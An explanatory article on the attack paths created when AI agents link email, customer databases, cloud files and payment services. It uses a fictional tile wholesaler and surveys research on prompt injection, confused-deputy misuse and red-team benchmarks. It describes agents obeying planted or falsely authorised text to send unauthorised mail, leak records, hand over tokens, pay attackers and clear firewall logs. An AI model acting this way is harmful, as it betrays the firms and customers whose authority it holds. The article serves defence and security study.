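# AI agents that connect business software, and the attack paths they create across email, cloud, customer and payment systems

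## What AI agents connect, and how

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses and carries out a series of actions using software tools. Companies now connect agents to their mailboxes, file stores, customer databases, cloud accounts and payment services. A connected agent can read a complaint in one system and issue a refund in another, which used to require a person. These connections also give outsiders a new way in, because an agent acts on what it reads, including text written by strangers. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

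### A firm with four systems

Pennick Tiles, a fictional wholesaler with thirty employees, runs on four systems. Before the firm used any AI agents, each system had its own logins and its own way of working.

| System | Who could put text in | Who could read it | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales mailbox | Anyone with the address | Four sales clerks | The clerks, who sent mail in the firm's name |
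| Customer database | The clerks; outsiders, through the website's contact form | The clerks and the owner | The clerks, who edited and exported records |
| Cloud files | All staff; suppliers, through an upload folder | All staff, except for a folder of contracts and bank details that only the owner and the bookkeeper could open | All staff, who shared files by link |
| Payments | The bookkeeper and the owner | The same two | The bookkeeper, with the owner's approval above €1,000 |

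Outsiders could write to three of these systems but couldn't act in any of them. When a customer wanted money back, a clerk read the email, looked up the order in the customer database (often called a CRM, of which Salesforce is the best known), checked the returns policy in the cloud files and asked the bookkeeper for the refund. People carried the information from one system to the next, and might notice a problem at each handover. Fraudsters have long talked bookkeepers into paying false invoices, but they had to persuade at least one person, and often more.

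### From fixed rules to free text

Firms connected their software long before AI agents existed. Microsoft's guide to permissions for outside access to its mail, calendars and files gives the example of a scheduling app that reads a user's Outlook calendar and writes new jobs into it. Pennick's contact form is a similar link, which copies a visitor's name, address and message into three fields of the customer database. If a visitor types "refund all my orders" in the message box, the program copies those words into the notes field and stops. Unless the code has a flaw, nothing a visitor types can change what the program does.

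An agent chooses its next step based on the content it reads. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, considers the ability to decide which tools to use a defining feature of agents. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the work as a loop in which the agent plans, selects a tool, executes the action and updates its record of the current state, repeating until it meets the goal, uses up its budget or refuses to continue.

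Suppose Pennick's agent receives an email about two boxes of tiles that arrived broken. It finds the order in the customer database, opens the returns policy, requests a refund of €84 through the payment service and writes a reply. Nobody at Pennick wrote a rule for that sequence, and the agent would have taken different steps if the customer had asked for replacement tiles. Businesses buy agents for this flexibility, but it changes what a security review has to examine. A reviewer could learn everything an older integration could do by reading its rules, whereas an agent's possible actions are limited mainly by its permissions.

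### How an agent gets its access

To link the agent to the mailbox, a Pennick clerk must first accept the permissions it requests on a sign-in page. Under Microsoft's rules, an administrator can consent on behalf of all users, and only an administrator can approve a program that will run with no user signed in. Large firms find individual consent tiresome because every employee has to authorise every service separately. An extension to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software, lets an administrator approve a service once. Employees then find it connected at their first login, within the limits of their groups and roles. This gives security staff one policy and one audit trail, but fewer people look at the list of what the agent may do, because employees no longer go through a consent screen for each service.

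Consent produces an OAuth token, which lets one program use an account in another without the password. Microsoft defines OAuth as the standard that lets a third-party app reach web-hosted resources on behalf of a user. Each token carries scopes, which list what it permits. Among Microsoft's scopes, Calendars.Read lets a program read a user's calendar, Calendars.ReadWrite also lets it make changes, and Mail.Send lets it send mail as the user. A single scope may be the difference between an agent that can summarise Pennick's inbox and one that can write to every customer in Pennick's name.

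The program that runs the agent then stores the token. Storage matters because these are bearer tokens, which give access to anyone who presents them. The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol require a service to reject any token that was not issued for that service, and they require client programs to keep confidential the refresh tokens used to obtain new access tokens. But the same rules make authorization optional. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security notice from the US National Security Agency, reports that many implementations leave out authentication entirely, and that the core standard does not require tokens to expire or be replaced.

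An agent's scopes can also grow. If it tries an action its token doesn't cover, the service can return an error that names the missing scope. Under the Model Context Protocol, the agent's software should then request a new token that covers both the scopes it requested before and the ones it now needs. This keeps the user's task from failing, but an agent that started with permission to read orders may, months later, hold every permission it has ever needed, including those it needed only once.

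Once the agent has a stored token, it can call tools through a connector, which lets it read from or act in one business system. Developers used to build each connector separately for each AI product. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gave them a common format, and the NSA now describes it as the de facto standard. According to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*, Anthropic lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that have adopted MCP. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 950 connectors in the directory for its own model, Claude.

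Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that governs actions, describes how an agent uses tools through a connector. The agent's software requests a list of tools from the connector. Each entry has a name, usually a plain-language description, and a form for the details the tool needs; a refund tool might need an order number and an amount. The model reads the list, picks a tool and fills in the form. The software sends the call to the connector, which carries it out in the business system and returns the result to the model, most often as text. A connector may limit the list to the tools that the token's scopes allow.

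Whoever builds the product largely decides where a person fits into this exchange. The Model Context Protocol standard recommends but does not require that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. The July 2026 revision, announced in Model Context Protocol (2026), makes it easier for a connector to pause mid-call and question the user. The database company Supabase plans to use this to have users confirm any query that would delete data. The NSA warns that a connector the user has already approved can often change what it does, or what data it reaches, without asking again, so approving the connector itself is a weaker check than it looks.

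### Whose authority the agent uses

Every token represents somebody's authority, and it matters whose. In the most cautious arrangement, the agent has only the authority of the person using it. In Microsoft's example, a program with permission to read all files on behalf of a user called Tom can read every file Tom can open, and no others. If a Pennick clerk's agent works this way, it cannot open the folder of bank details, because the clerk cannot.

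The limit is only as strict as the person's own access. The NSA describes a case in which users gave blanket access to a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The connector's tools could read a user's private projects and write to public ones, and the lack of finer permissions let malicious or compromised tools copy private material into public view. The user was entitled to do both, but had no way to specify that the agent should not write to a public project after reading a private one.

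An agent may instead have its own account. Permission to read all files, which covered only Tom's files when the agent used his account, then covers every file in the organisation. Firms choose this for agents that run overnight or answer mail when nobody is signed in. Microsoft blocks some high-risk permissions outright for agents that have their own identity in its system, which suggests it does not expect administrators to refuse every excessive request.

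An agent that many people share needs the most care. Say Pennick's bookkeeper connects the agent to the payment service with the bookkeeper's own token, and the firm then lets all four clerks type requests to the agent. Each clerk can now ask for a payment that no clerk could make alone. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its own authority for a person who lacks it. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a hypothetical example of an agent that installs software updates and has wide write access across a company's machines. An employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because the system checks only the agent's permissions, not the employee's. The employee needs no technical skill to do this.

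### Data and instructions in one stream

The troublemaker in that example could talk to the agent, but *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker does not need to. Researchers already knew about prompt injection, in which a user types instructions that override a chatbot's rules. The paper introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text where the model will read it while working, and the model follows the text as an instruction. Greshake and colleagues tried this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page the user had open in the browser. Instructions on the page steered the chatbot even when the user could not see them. Greshake and colleagues also foresaw the risk in business use, where one incoming message might cause a personal assistant that reads email to access private data and send mail.

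Harmless prompt injections are easy to find on the open web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found 1,463 pages, all on two sites, with text that tells any AI model to drop its earlier instructions and tell a story about some topic. If a person asks an assistant to summarise such a page and gets a story instead, the injection has worked. Most attempts fail. When the researchers tested 13 models on text of this sort, the compliance rate varied with the model and how the page reached it, but was never more than 8% of trials.

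The cause is the way language models take in text. A well-built database program sends commands and customer text separately, and never runs the text as a command. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the clerk's request, the customer's email and the result of the last tool call as one long sequence, which it continues. Developers label the parts, and training teaches models to give the developer's part more weight, but a cleverly worded email can sometimes overcome this learned behavior. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the weakness to the lack of any reliable mechanism for keeping instructions and data apart.

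Pennick bought its agent to act on emails, so it cannot simply tell the model to ignore all instructions in them. "Please send the replacement to our new warehouse" is an instruction from outside the company that the agent should usually follow. Whether it should do so in a given case depends on who sent the message and what that person is authorized to request, and the agent often cannot determine either from the text alone.

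### Three ways a connection can go wrong

An outsider may steer the agent by planting text in Pennick's inbox, contact form or upload folder that the agent treats as a task. The agent then acts with the firm's own valid token, so the logs show a trusted program operating normally. The Australian Signals Directorate expects this kind of misuse to take longer to detect for that reason.

An attacker can also steal the agent's token and use it to access the mailbox or customer database directly, without going through the model. The Australian Signals Directorate says this risk arises when firms leave keys unchanged for long periods, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. In the Salesloft Drift breach of 2025, intruders used tokens taken from a sales-chat product to copy records out of many companies' Salesforce databases.

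An agent can also make mistakes without an attacker's involvement. It might refund the wrong one of two customers called Jensen, or take a vague request further than anyone meant. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is told to keep a system running as much as possible and switches off security updates because they require a restart.

A single case can combine trickery and theft. When Unit 42 attacked a mock investment adviser it had built out of several agents, one attack used manipulative requests to make an agent hand over a cloud access token. It still helps to distinguish the causes, because their remedies differ. A filter that catches planted text in incoming mail does not stop a thief who already holds a token. Replacing tokens every hour does little against planted text, since the agent will use the new token as it used the old one. Neither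 measure helps when the agent misreads a legitimate email. Narrow scopes reduce the damage whatever the cause. If no token within the agent's reach covers refunds, Pennick's agent cannot send the money to the wrong Jensen, and nobody can trick it into paying or steal a token from it that allows refunds.

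## Why a connection becomes an attack path

Pennick wants its agent to issue refunds, so the agent needs authority that the customers writing to it lack. Programmers met this arrangement long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave it the name security engineers still use.

### A compiler with two masters

Hardy's story took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare's engineers gave it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write the debugging notes to it. The operating system checked that the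 compiler had permission to write to that file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The customer had no right to touch that file, and the code that wrote the notes was correct. Hardy traced the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the licence from Tymshare. The compiler had no way to specify which authority to use for a given file.

At Pennick, the agent corresponds to the compiler, its payment token to the licence, and the customer's email to the file name. The payment service checks the token, as the operating system checked the licence, but has no information about whose instructions the agent is following. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) formally defines a case in which an agent uses a permission that the user who started the task lacks. This definition fits the clerks who share the bookkeeper's token.

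That definition assumes a user who has logged in. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to prompt injection, where text from someone with no authority of their own gets the agent to act with the user's authority. They point out that an inbox is both a resource that the agent needs permission to open and a source of instructions from anyone who has the address. A permission check covers only whether the agent may open the inbox.

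Tymshare first added a command that let the compiler switch between its two authorities. But some programs soon needed more than two, and the rules for opening a file already contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy preferred capabilities, which each identify a resource and grant the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the customer's own output file, and the compiler would never look up a file by name. Pennick's equivalent would be a single-use right to refund one order, up to €84. Planted text could then misdirect at most that refund. But somebody other than the model would have to issue the right, and Pennick bought the agent to avoid having anyone look at each refund.

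### Linked apps before language models

IFTTT ("if this, then that") is a service that lets people connect two online accounts with a one-line rule made up of a trigger and an action. For example, when a new email arrives, a rule can save its attachments to a cloud folder. Zapier and Microsoft Flow work the same way. In *If This Then What?* (2018), Bastys, Balliu and Sabelfeld showed that on all three platforms a malicious author could publish a rule that secretly copied private data, such as photos, from the people who installed it.

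Honest recipes can be unsafe too. Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues (2017), in *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite*, analysed 19,323 different published recipes, most of which other researchers had gathered, and gave every trigger and action two labels. A secrecy label recorded who could know about the event, and an integrity label recorded who could cause it. They then applied two rules from the theory of information flow:

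- **Secrecy:** information must not pass from a private source to a place where more people can see it.
- **Integrity:** a less trusted source must not control something that only a more trusted person should control.

A recipe that posts every phone photo to a public Flickr page breaks the secrecy rule. One that sets a phone's wallpaper to the most popular picture on a public forum breaks the integrity rule, because the forum's members now determine the wallpaper. Of the recipes, 49.9% broke at least one rule, or 37.0% excluding cases that depend on the user's settings. Integrity violations were more common than secrecy violations.

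Surbatovich and colleagues also found recipes that triggered other recipes. When a user was tagged in a Facebook picture, one recipe saved the picture to the user's photo album, and another published new photos from that album on Flickr, so a stranger could cause a public post by tagging the user. Simulated accounts with thirty recipes had between one and two such chains on average, nearly always two recipes long. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, formally relate Hardy's problem to the integrity rule, so the compiler and the wallpaper are both examples of the same weakness.

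A recipe's owner chooses one trigger and one action, so a researcher can label and judge that pair. Pennick's agent can read four systems and act outwardly in three ways: sending mail, sharing files and making payments. All twelve combinations are available at once, and the agent chooses among them based on what it reads. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes an agent that fetches a web page with hidden text, reads a local file and sends the file's contents to a web address. Each step is a normal use of a tool and both connectors work correctly, so testing either connector alone would not reveal the path.

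### Three ingredients and a count

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against combining in one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Untrusted content can then steer the agent, which breaks the integrity rule, and the agent can send private data to the attacker, which breaks the secrecy rule. Willison lists cases from ChatGPT in April 2023 to the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outward channel. When a firm combines connectors from several makers, no single vendor can close that channel for the whole set.

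The checklist becomes a count if one asks how many ways there are to pick one of each ingredient. An agent with *u* untrusted sources, *p* private stores and *x* outward channels has *u* × *p* × *x* possible theft paths. Pennick has kept the suppliers' upload folder out of its agent's reach, which leaves these:

| System | Untrusted source | Private store | Outward channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales mailbox | Yes | Yes | Yes, sending mail |
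| Customer database | Yes, through the contact form | Yes | No |
| Cloud files | No | Yes | Yes, sharing by link |
| Payments | No | Yes | No |
| **Total** | **2** | **4** | **2** |

The agent has 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 possible theft paths. A single system supplies all three ingredients in only one of them, where an email gets the agent to forward other mail. The other 15 exist because the agent joins systems. A planted instruction to pay needs neither a private store nor an outward channel, so the number of those paths is *u* times the number of payment tools, here 2 × 1 = 2.

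Now Pennick connects its team chat, which is open to guests such as freelance fitters. The chat is an untrusted source, a private store and an outward channel, so the number of theft paths rises to 3 × 5 × 3 = 45, and the number of payment paths rises to 3. One of the 29 new theft paths lies wholly inside the chat, so a reviewer who assesses the chat connector alone would miss the other 28.

A firm can easily leave something out of the inventory. Willison counts loading an image or showing a clickable link as outward channels, since the web address can carry data. If the agent's answers can display web images, the original 16 paths become 24. Giving the agent access to the upload folder would add a third untrusted source, which on its own would also raise the count from 16 to 24.

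Splitting the work between agents can reduce the number of attack paths to zero. Suppose one agent reads the mail and the contact form but cannot send anything, while another sends mail and shares files but never reads anything an outsider wrote. The reading agent has 2 × 4 × 0 paths and the sending agent has 0 × 4 × 2. But if the reading agent saves a summary that the sending agent opens, all 16 paths return, each with one extra step. The sending agent is also unlikely to question the summary, because language models implicitly trust the output of whatever comes before them in a chain (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

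*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) proposes a control for shared files. When an agent that has read sensitive or outside material writes a file, the system records this. Any agent that then reads the file cannot use the network until an authorised process has cleaned the contents. The same design can divide one agent's plan among several tokens so that no single token permits a dangerous combination. If the plan cannot be divided this way, the system rejects it.

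The split complicates refunds at Pennick. A refund for broken tiles begins with a stranger's email and ends with a payment, so some information has to pass between the two agents. The firm could allow only an order number and an amount through, which would leave no room for planted instructions, though either value could still be false. Or a clerk could pass the request on, as clerks did before.

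### Possible is not likely

The count covers possible paths, so Pennick's move from 16 to 45 does not make a theft nearly three times as likely. Research on linked apps shows how large the gap between possible paths and real risks can be. In *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?*, Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues (2020) examined 732 rules that 28 people had installed. The automatic labels flagged about 57% of them, roughly in line with the earlier study. When the researchers considered what each rule was for, they judged that just over 3% of all the rules could lead to secrecy harms and that 8.6% posed serious integrity risks.

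*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop from flagged risks to real ones among add-ons for AI agents. The study scanned all 211,575 possible pairs of 651 add-ons from a public registry, each of which had passed a safety check. The scanner flagged 22.25% of the pairs as dangerous in combination, for example because one add-on could read files and the other could reach the network. A human audit of 200 flags implied that about 18% of the flagged pairs posed real risks, or roughly 4% of all pairs by the paper's estimate.

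Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would use such a combination when a user directly asked them to download and run a program. Claude Haiku 4.5 started on the task in all 39 trials, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control test, compliance was highest with no add-ons installed, at 17 of 18 trials. They conclude that an agent's installed tools determine what it can reach, but whether it uses that access depends on the model.

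These low percentages are less reassuring for a business than for a hobbyist with smart lights, because they describe combinations that people happen to install, while an attacker can look for one that works. The count therefore predicts losses poorly, but it is useful for comparing two designs for the same firm. A count of zero is the most valuable result because, if the inventory is complete, it holds however badly the model behaves.

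### Five reference paths

The count treats every path as the same three-part chain. Dehghantanha sorts attacks by their sequence of steps into five reference paths that cover most of the observed exploits. Pennick's examples are invented.

| Path | How it runs | At Pennick |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt to tool | A user's request makes the agent misuse a tool | A clerk talks the agent into a payment the clerk could not make |
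| Outside content to tool | The agent reads planted text and acts on it | An email steers the agent into sending out customer records |
| Cross-tool pivot | An attacker uses one tool to prepare the conditions for misusing another | A false entry in the customer database later redirects a refund |
| Poisoned index | Planted documents enter the collection the agent searches and shape later answers | A clerk files a doctored price list, and the agent quotes from it |
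| Multi-agent hop | One agent passes planted text to others | The reading agent's summary misleads the sending agent |

The cross-tool pivot depends most directly on connections between business systems. In one of Dehghantanha's examples, an attacker uses a messaging tool to trick someone into revealing a password, then uses the password to get into a cloud service. Each step looks harmless alone, which makes the attack hard to detect.

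At Pennick, a pivot might start when an attacker sends an email in a regular customer's name, giving a new bank account for refunds. The agent records the account number in the customer database, as it would for an honest customer. Three weeks later the real customer returns some tiles, and the agent looks up the number and sends €640 to the attacker. The number came from a stranger, but the agent read it from the firm's own records. Any store the agent can write to, including its own memory, may become an untrusted source in this way, so the true value of *u* can exceed the number of places where outsiders write.

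*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) includes attacks built from parts that are harmless alone. In one, a connector leaves data where a second connector picks it up and includes it in its own authorised requests. The paper reduces all such cases to whether a request or a returned value carries an item to a destination that is not cleared for it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a malicious connector, even without access of its own, can use its tool description, which the model reads, to get the model to fetch secrets with other, trusted tools. It recommends isolating each capability and each flow of data, because isolating installed connectors from one another is not enough.

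Dehghantanha also proposes measuring distance, the number of steps on the shortest route from untrusted input to a privileged action. The route from Pennick's contact form to a refund has two steps, one into the model and one out to the payment tool. Requiring the bookkeeper's approval would add a third. Distance complements the count of routes, since a firm with 45 long routes may be safer than one with a single short route. However, the basic version gives every step the same weight, so a careful bookkeeper adds no more distance than a program that checks whether the amount is a number.

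### Whether prompt injection can be cured

Many of these paths would be harmless if engineers could stop models from obeying planted text. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this may never be completely possible. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers fixed this by keeping commands and user input separate. David C argues that training and labels only add this separation on top of a model that does nothing but predict the next piece of text, and therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

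Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn this argument into a theorem. A language model converts the developer's instructions and a stranger's email into numbers by the same method. Suppose an ideal observer sees those numbers and has to guess which source a piece of text came from, with both equally likely. The observer's lowest possible error rate is

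½ × (1 − *D*),

where *D* measures how far the two sets of numbers differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. Since instructions and emails share words, and each word starts out as the same numbers wherever it appears, *D* is below 1 and some error remains.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that errors are frequent. If *D* were 0.98, the ideal observer would be wrong 1% of the time. The overlap is certain for single words, but Pant and colleagues only assume it for the later stages of processing, where the model takes context into account.

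According to *The Defense Trilemma* (2026), a filter that rewrites prompts before they reach the model cannot treat similar prompts similarly, leave safe prompts unchanged and make every output safe at the same time. Willison is scornful of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which is a failing grade in web application security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried twenty times would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. But failed attempts leave traces, and David C advises firms to watch for them.

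Some attacks could still work even if an agent perfectly separated instructions from data. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, and whether the agent should pay depends on whether the approval is real. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found that false data of a more technical kind could make several commercial agents click or run things their users had not intended, also without any planted instruction.

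Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof compares an honest situation with a fraudulent one that looks identical to the agent, so the agent must act with the same probability in both. An agent that pays 90% of such requests pays 90% of the fraudulent ones. If the firm makes it stricter, so that it pays only 10%, it refuses 90% of the honest ones. The share of fraudulent requests it pays and the share of honest requests it refuses always add up to 100%, however capable the model is.

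In their experiments, false context often led an email assistant to send replies the user had not authorised. An attacking model that knew the assistant's standing instructions wrote the messages, revising each up to fifteen times in three separate runs. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with under 1% for ordinary, unrevised emails. Its most common successful tactic was to invent an earlier approval from the user. The assistant ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the same messages also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. Two commercial-grade filters did about as well as chance at distinguishing emails that falsely claimed authority from ordinary ones.

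In one comparison, a Llama model sent unauthorised replies to 54% of the emails that claimed authority, while a version trained to resist prompt injection did so for 88%. The researchers suggest that the training taught the model to ignore the typical wording of attacks, which these emails did not contain.

These percentages are for particular models and could fall with better ones. The proof applies to any model, but only if the honest and fraudulent cases look the same after every check the agent can make. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this varies between deployments. Pennick's agent can look up whether an order exists, what it cost and which card was used. It cannot confirm that the tiles arrived broken, so the trade-off applies in full to that claim.

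### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

A firm can accept that planted text will sometimes fool the model, and instead limit the harm that follows. Pant and colleagues' theorem does not cover designs in which a separate program decides whether a tool call goes ahead. David C recommends safeguards of this kind, written as ordinary code, and passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. A stranger who writes to Pennick can ask for a refund but can't order one, so under this rule the agent could only file a request while reading the stranger's email. Designs such as CaMeL, FIDES and the Rule of Two also limit what a model can do after it has read untrusted text.

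*DelegateGuard* (2026) revives Hardy's capabilities for agents that hand work to one another. Each handover can narrow the original permission but never widen it, and the paper proves that this contains several harms, including theft through outside destinations that the task did not permit. It also proves that a monitor cannot stop a leak through a channel that is both permitted and visible to outsiders if it ignores the content and quantity of messages. Pennick's replies to customers are such a channel. The agent must be able to answer enquiries, and an answer could include another customer's address, so the firm would still need to check what the replies contain.

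Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that a strict barrier also blocks honest requests, because the agent can no longer act on a genuine approval that arrives by email. This criticism is fair if the barrier cuts off all outside content. Pennick could instead let the agent act on emails but have a program outside the model restrict refunds to the card that paid and to no more than the price of the order. An attacker who never bought anything would then get no money, however persuasive the email, but a dishonest customer could still get €84 back for intact tiles, as a trusting clerk might also have allowed.

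It matters that the limit is enforced outside the model. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, a colleague's email thread combined a permitted internal task with a request to message an outsider, which the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of scenarios. When the user's instructions said that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and from 34% to zero for GPT-5.4. A rule in code that held every outside message for approval would have stopped the remaining 12% too.

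Such rules usually check one action at a time. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on how agents get permission to act, and they list the lack of limits on accumulated actions among the main gaps in existing mechanisms. A refund of €84 to the original card passes every check Pennick has set. If a fraud ring with a hundred real orders claims broken tiles on the same night, the agent pays out €8,400 because each refund passes on its own.

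## Controlled tests of attacks on agents with several business tools

Counting attack paths shows where an attack could go, but not how often an agent would follow one. To measure this, researchers build imitation mailboxes, customer databases and bank accounts, plant malicious text in them and record what the agent does. They report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Published rates range from zero to 100%. Much of that variation reflects how hard the attacker tried, so a rate is hard to interpret without a description of the attack.

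### Fixed attacks and tailored ones

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published AgentDojo in 2024, and most later researchers use this test environment or compare their work with it. It simulates an office with email and a cloud drive, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel service. The first version had 97 tasks for an agent, such as paying a bill, and 629 test cases that each combined a task with an attacker's goal. The attacker's text was in something the agent would read during the task, such as the description of an earlier bank transfer. A program then checked the simulated accounts to see whether the agent had paid the bill and whether it had also sent money to the attacker. The best agents of the time completed fewer than 66% of the tasks when nobody attacked them, and attacks on those agents succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases.

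In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, used AgentDojo to test an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. Specialists from the institute and its British counterpart then wrote new attacks for that model and tested them on tasks they had not used while writing them. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The model and its tools had not changed, so the original 11% mostly reflected the weakness of the old attack.

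Models now resist almost all of the old attacks. In 2026, Choi and colleagues ran 935 of AgentDojo's planted instructions against GPT-5.2, and 0.2% worked, which they credit to the model's training. But the gap that the government testers found has not closed. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email assistant ignored nearly all ordinary messages but fell for nearly all tailored ones. A vendor's low AgentDojo score shows that its agent ignores text that has been public since 2024, so a buyer should also ask how the agent handled attacks written specifically for it.

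### Contests with thousands of attackers

Two contests recruited the public to write tailored attacks. In LLMail-Inject, which Microsoft and several universities opened in December 2024, participants attacked a simulated email assistant by emailing it. They had to make the assistant send a message to an address of their choice while its user was asking about something else. A winning email had to be among the messages the assistant retrieved, get past the defences and make the assistant call its mail tool with the correct details. The 839 participants submitted 208,095 different attacks.

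Sahar Abdelnabi, one of the organisers, later used a language model to do the participants' job in the email experiment with Bagdasarian. A criminal who wants tailored attacks therefore no longer needs hundreds of volunteers or much skill.

The security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a bigger competition in March and April 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. Only about 3.3% of the attempts, or more than 60,000, made an agent break a rule, but the organisers found that nearly all the agents broke most of their rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

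AI companies now test new models against Gray Swan's attacks before release. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark.

### Why a low rate can still be high

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

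1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The part in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power *k* gives the chance that all *k* attempts fail. For *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, that chance is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Attempts on real models aren't independent, so actual success rates can be much lower than the formula predicts. In February 2026, Anthropic released a system card, a document describing its tests of a new model. VentureBeat reported from it that, in one setting without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Under the formula, eight attempts would have been enough to reach that rate, and 200 would have made success practically certain. In 2025, the US government testers found that repeating each attack 25 times raised the average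 success rate from 57% to 80%, while the formula would have predicted nearly 100%.

The likely reason is that some goals are much harder than others. Suppose each attempt has a 22% chance of success for 80 of 100 attack goals and no chance for the other 20. The average success rate for one attempt is 17.6%, but with repeated attempts the share of goals achieved levels off at 80%. Using the average rate in the formula therefore overstates the danger from mere repetition. It can also understate the danger from an attacker who learns from each failure, because the chance of success then rises with each attempt.

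The figures that companies and governments have published since 2025 have to be read with the number of attempts in mind:

| Agent or source | Date | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | January 2025 | US government test, strongest new attack | 81% |
| Anthropic's system card, as reported by VentureBeat | February 2026 | One attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| The same | February 2026 | Up to 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
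| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Adaptive attacks on coding agents | 2.09% and 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol | August 2026 | Instructions hidden in content the agent processes | 2.94%, 3.32% and 3.77% |

The coding figures come from Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), and the last row comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Scores have improved, but the rows can't be ranked because each company chose its own attackers, tools and goals. An agent that writes code in a closed environment also reads different material from one that answers a sales mailbox.

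OpenAI generated its attacks with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. About 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user types the override, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Hidden instructions succeeded 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often. At Pennick, a hostile email would therefore be more likely to succeed than a dishonest clerk arguing with the agent. An attacker using hidden instructions would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 18 independent attempts.

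Newer models have continued the trend. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test it covers. But Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, so better resistance to planted text does not imply better resistance to a dishonest user.

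### From one product into another

AgentDojo's office, bank and travel service are generic. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) is closer to the software that firms actually link. It imitates 24 products, including Gmail, Slack, Salesforce, Jira and Workday, and gives the agent the same tools as the real ones. StackOne, the company that built the test, has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells connectors, and the paper also introduces the company's own filter against these attacks.

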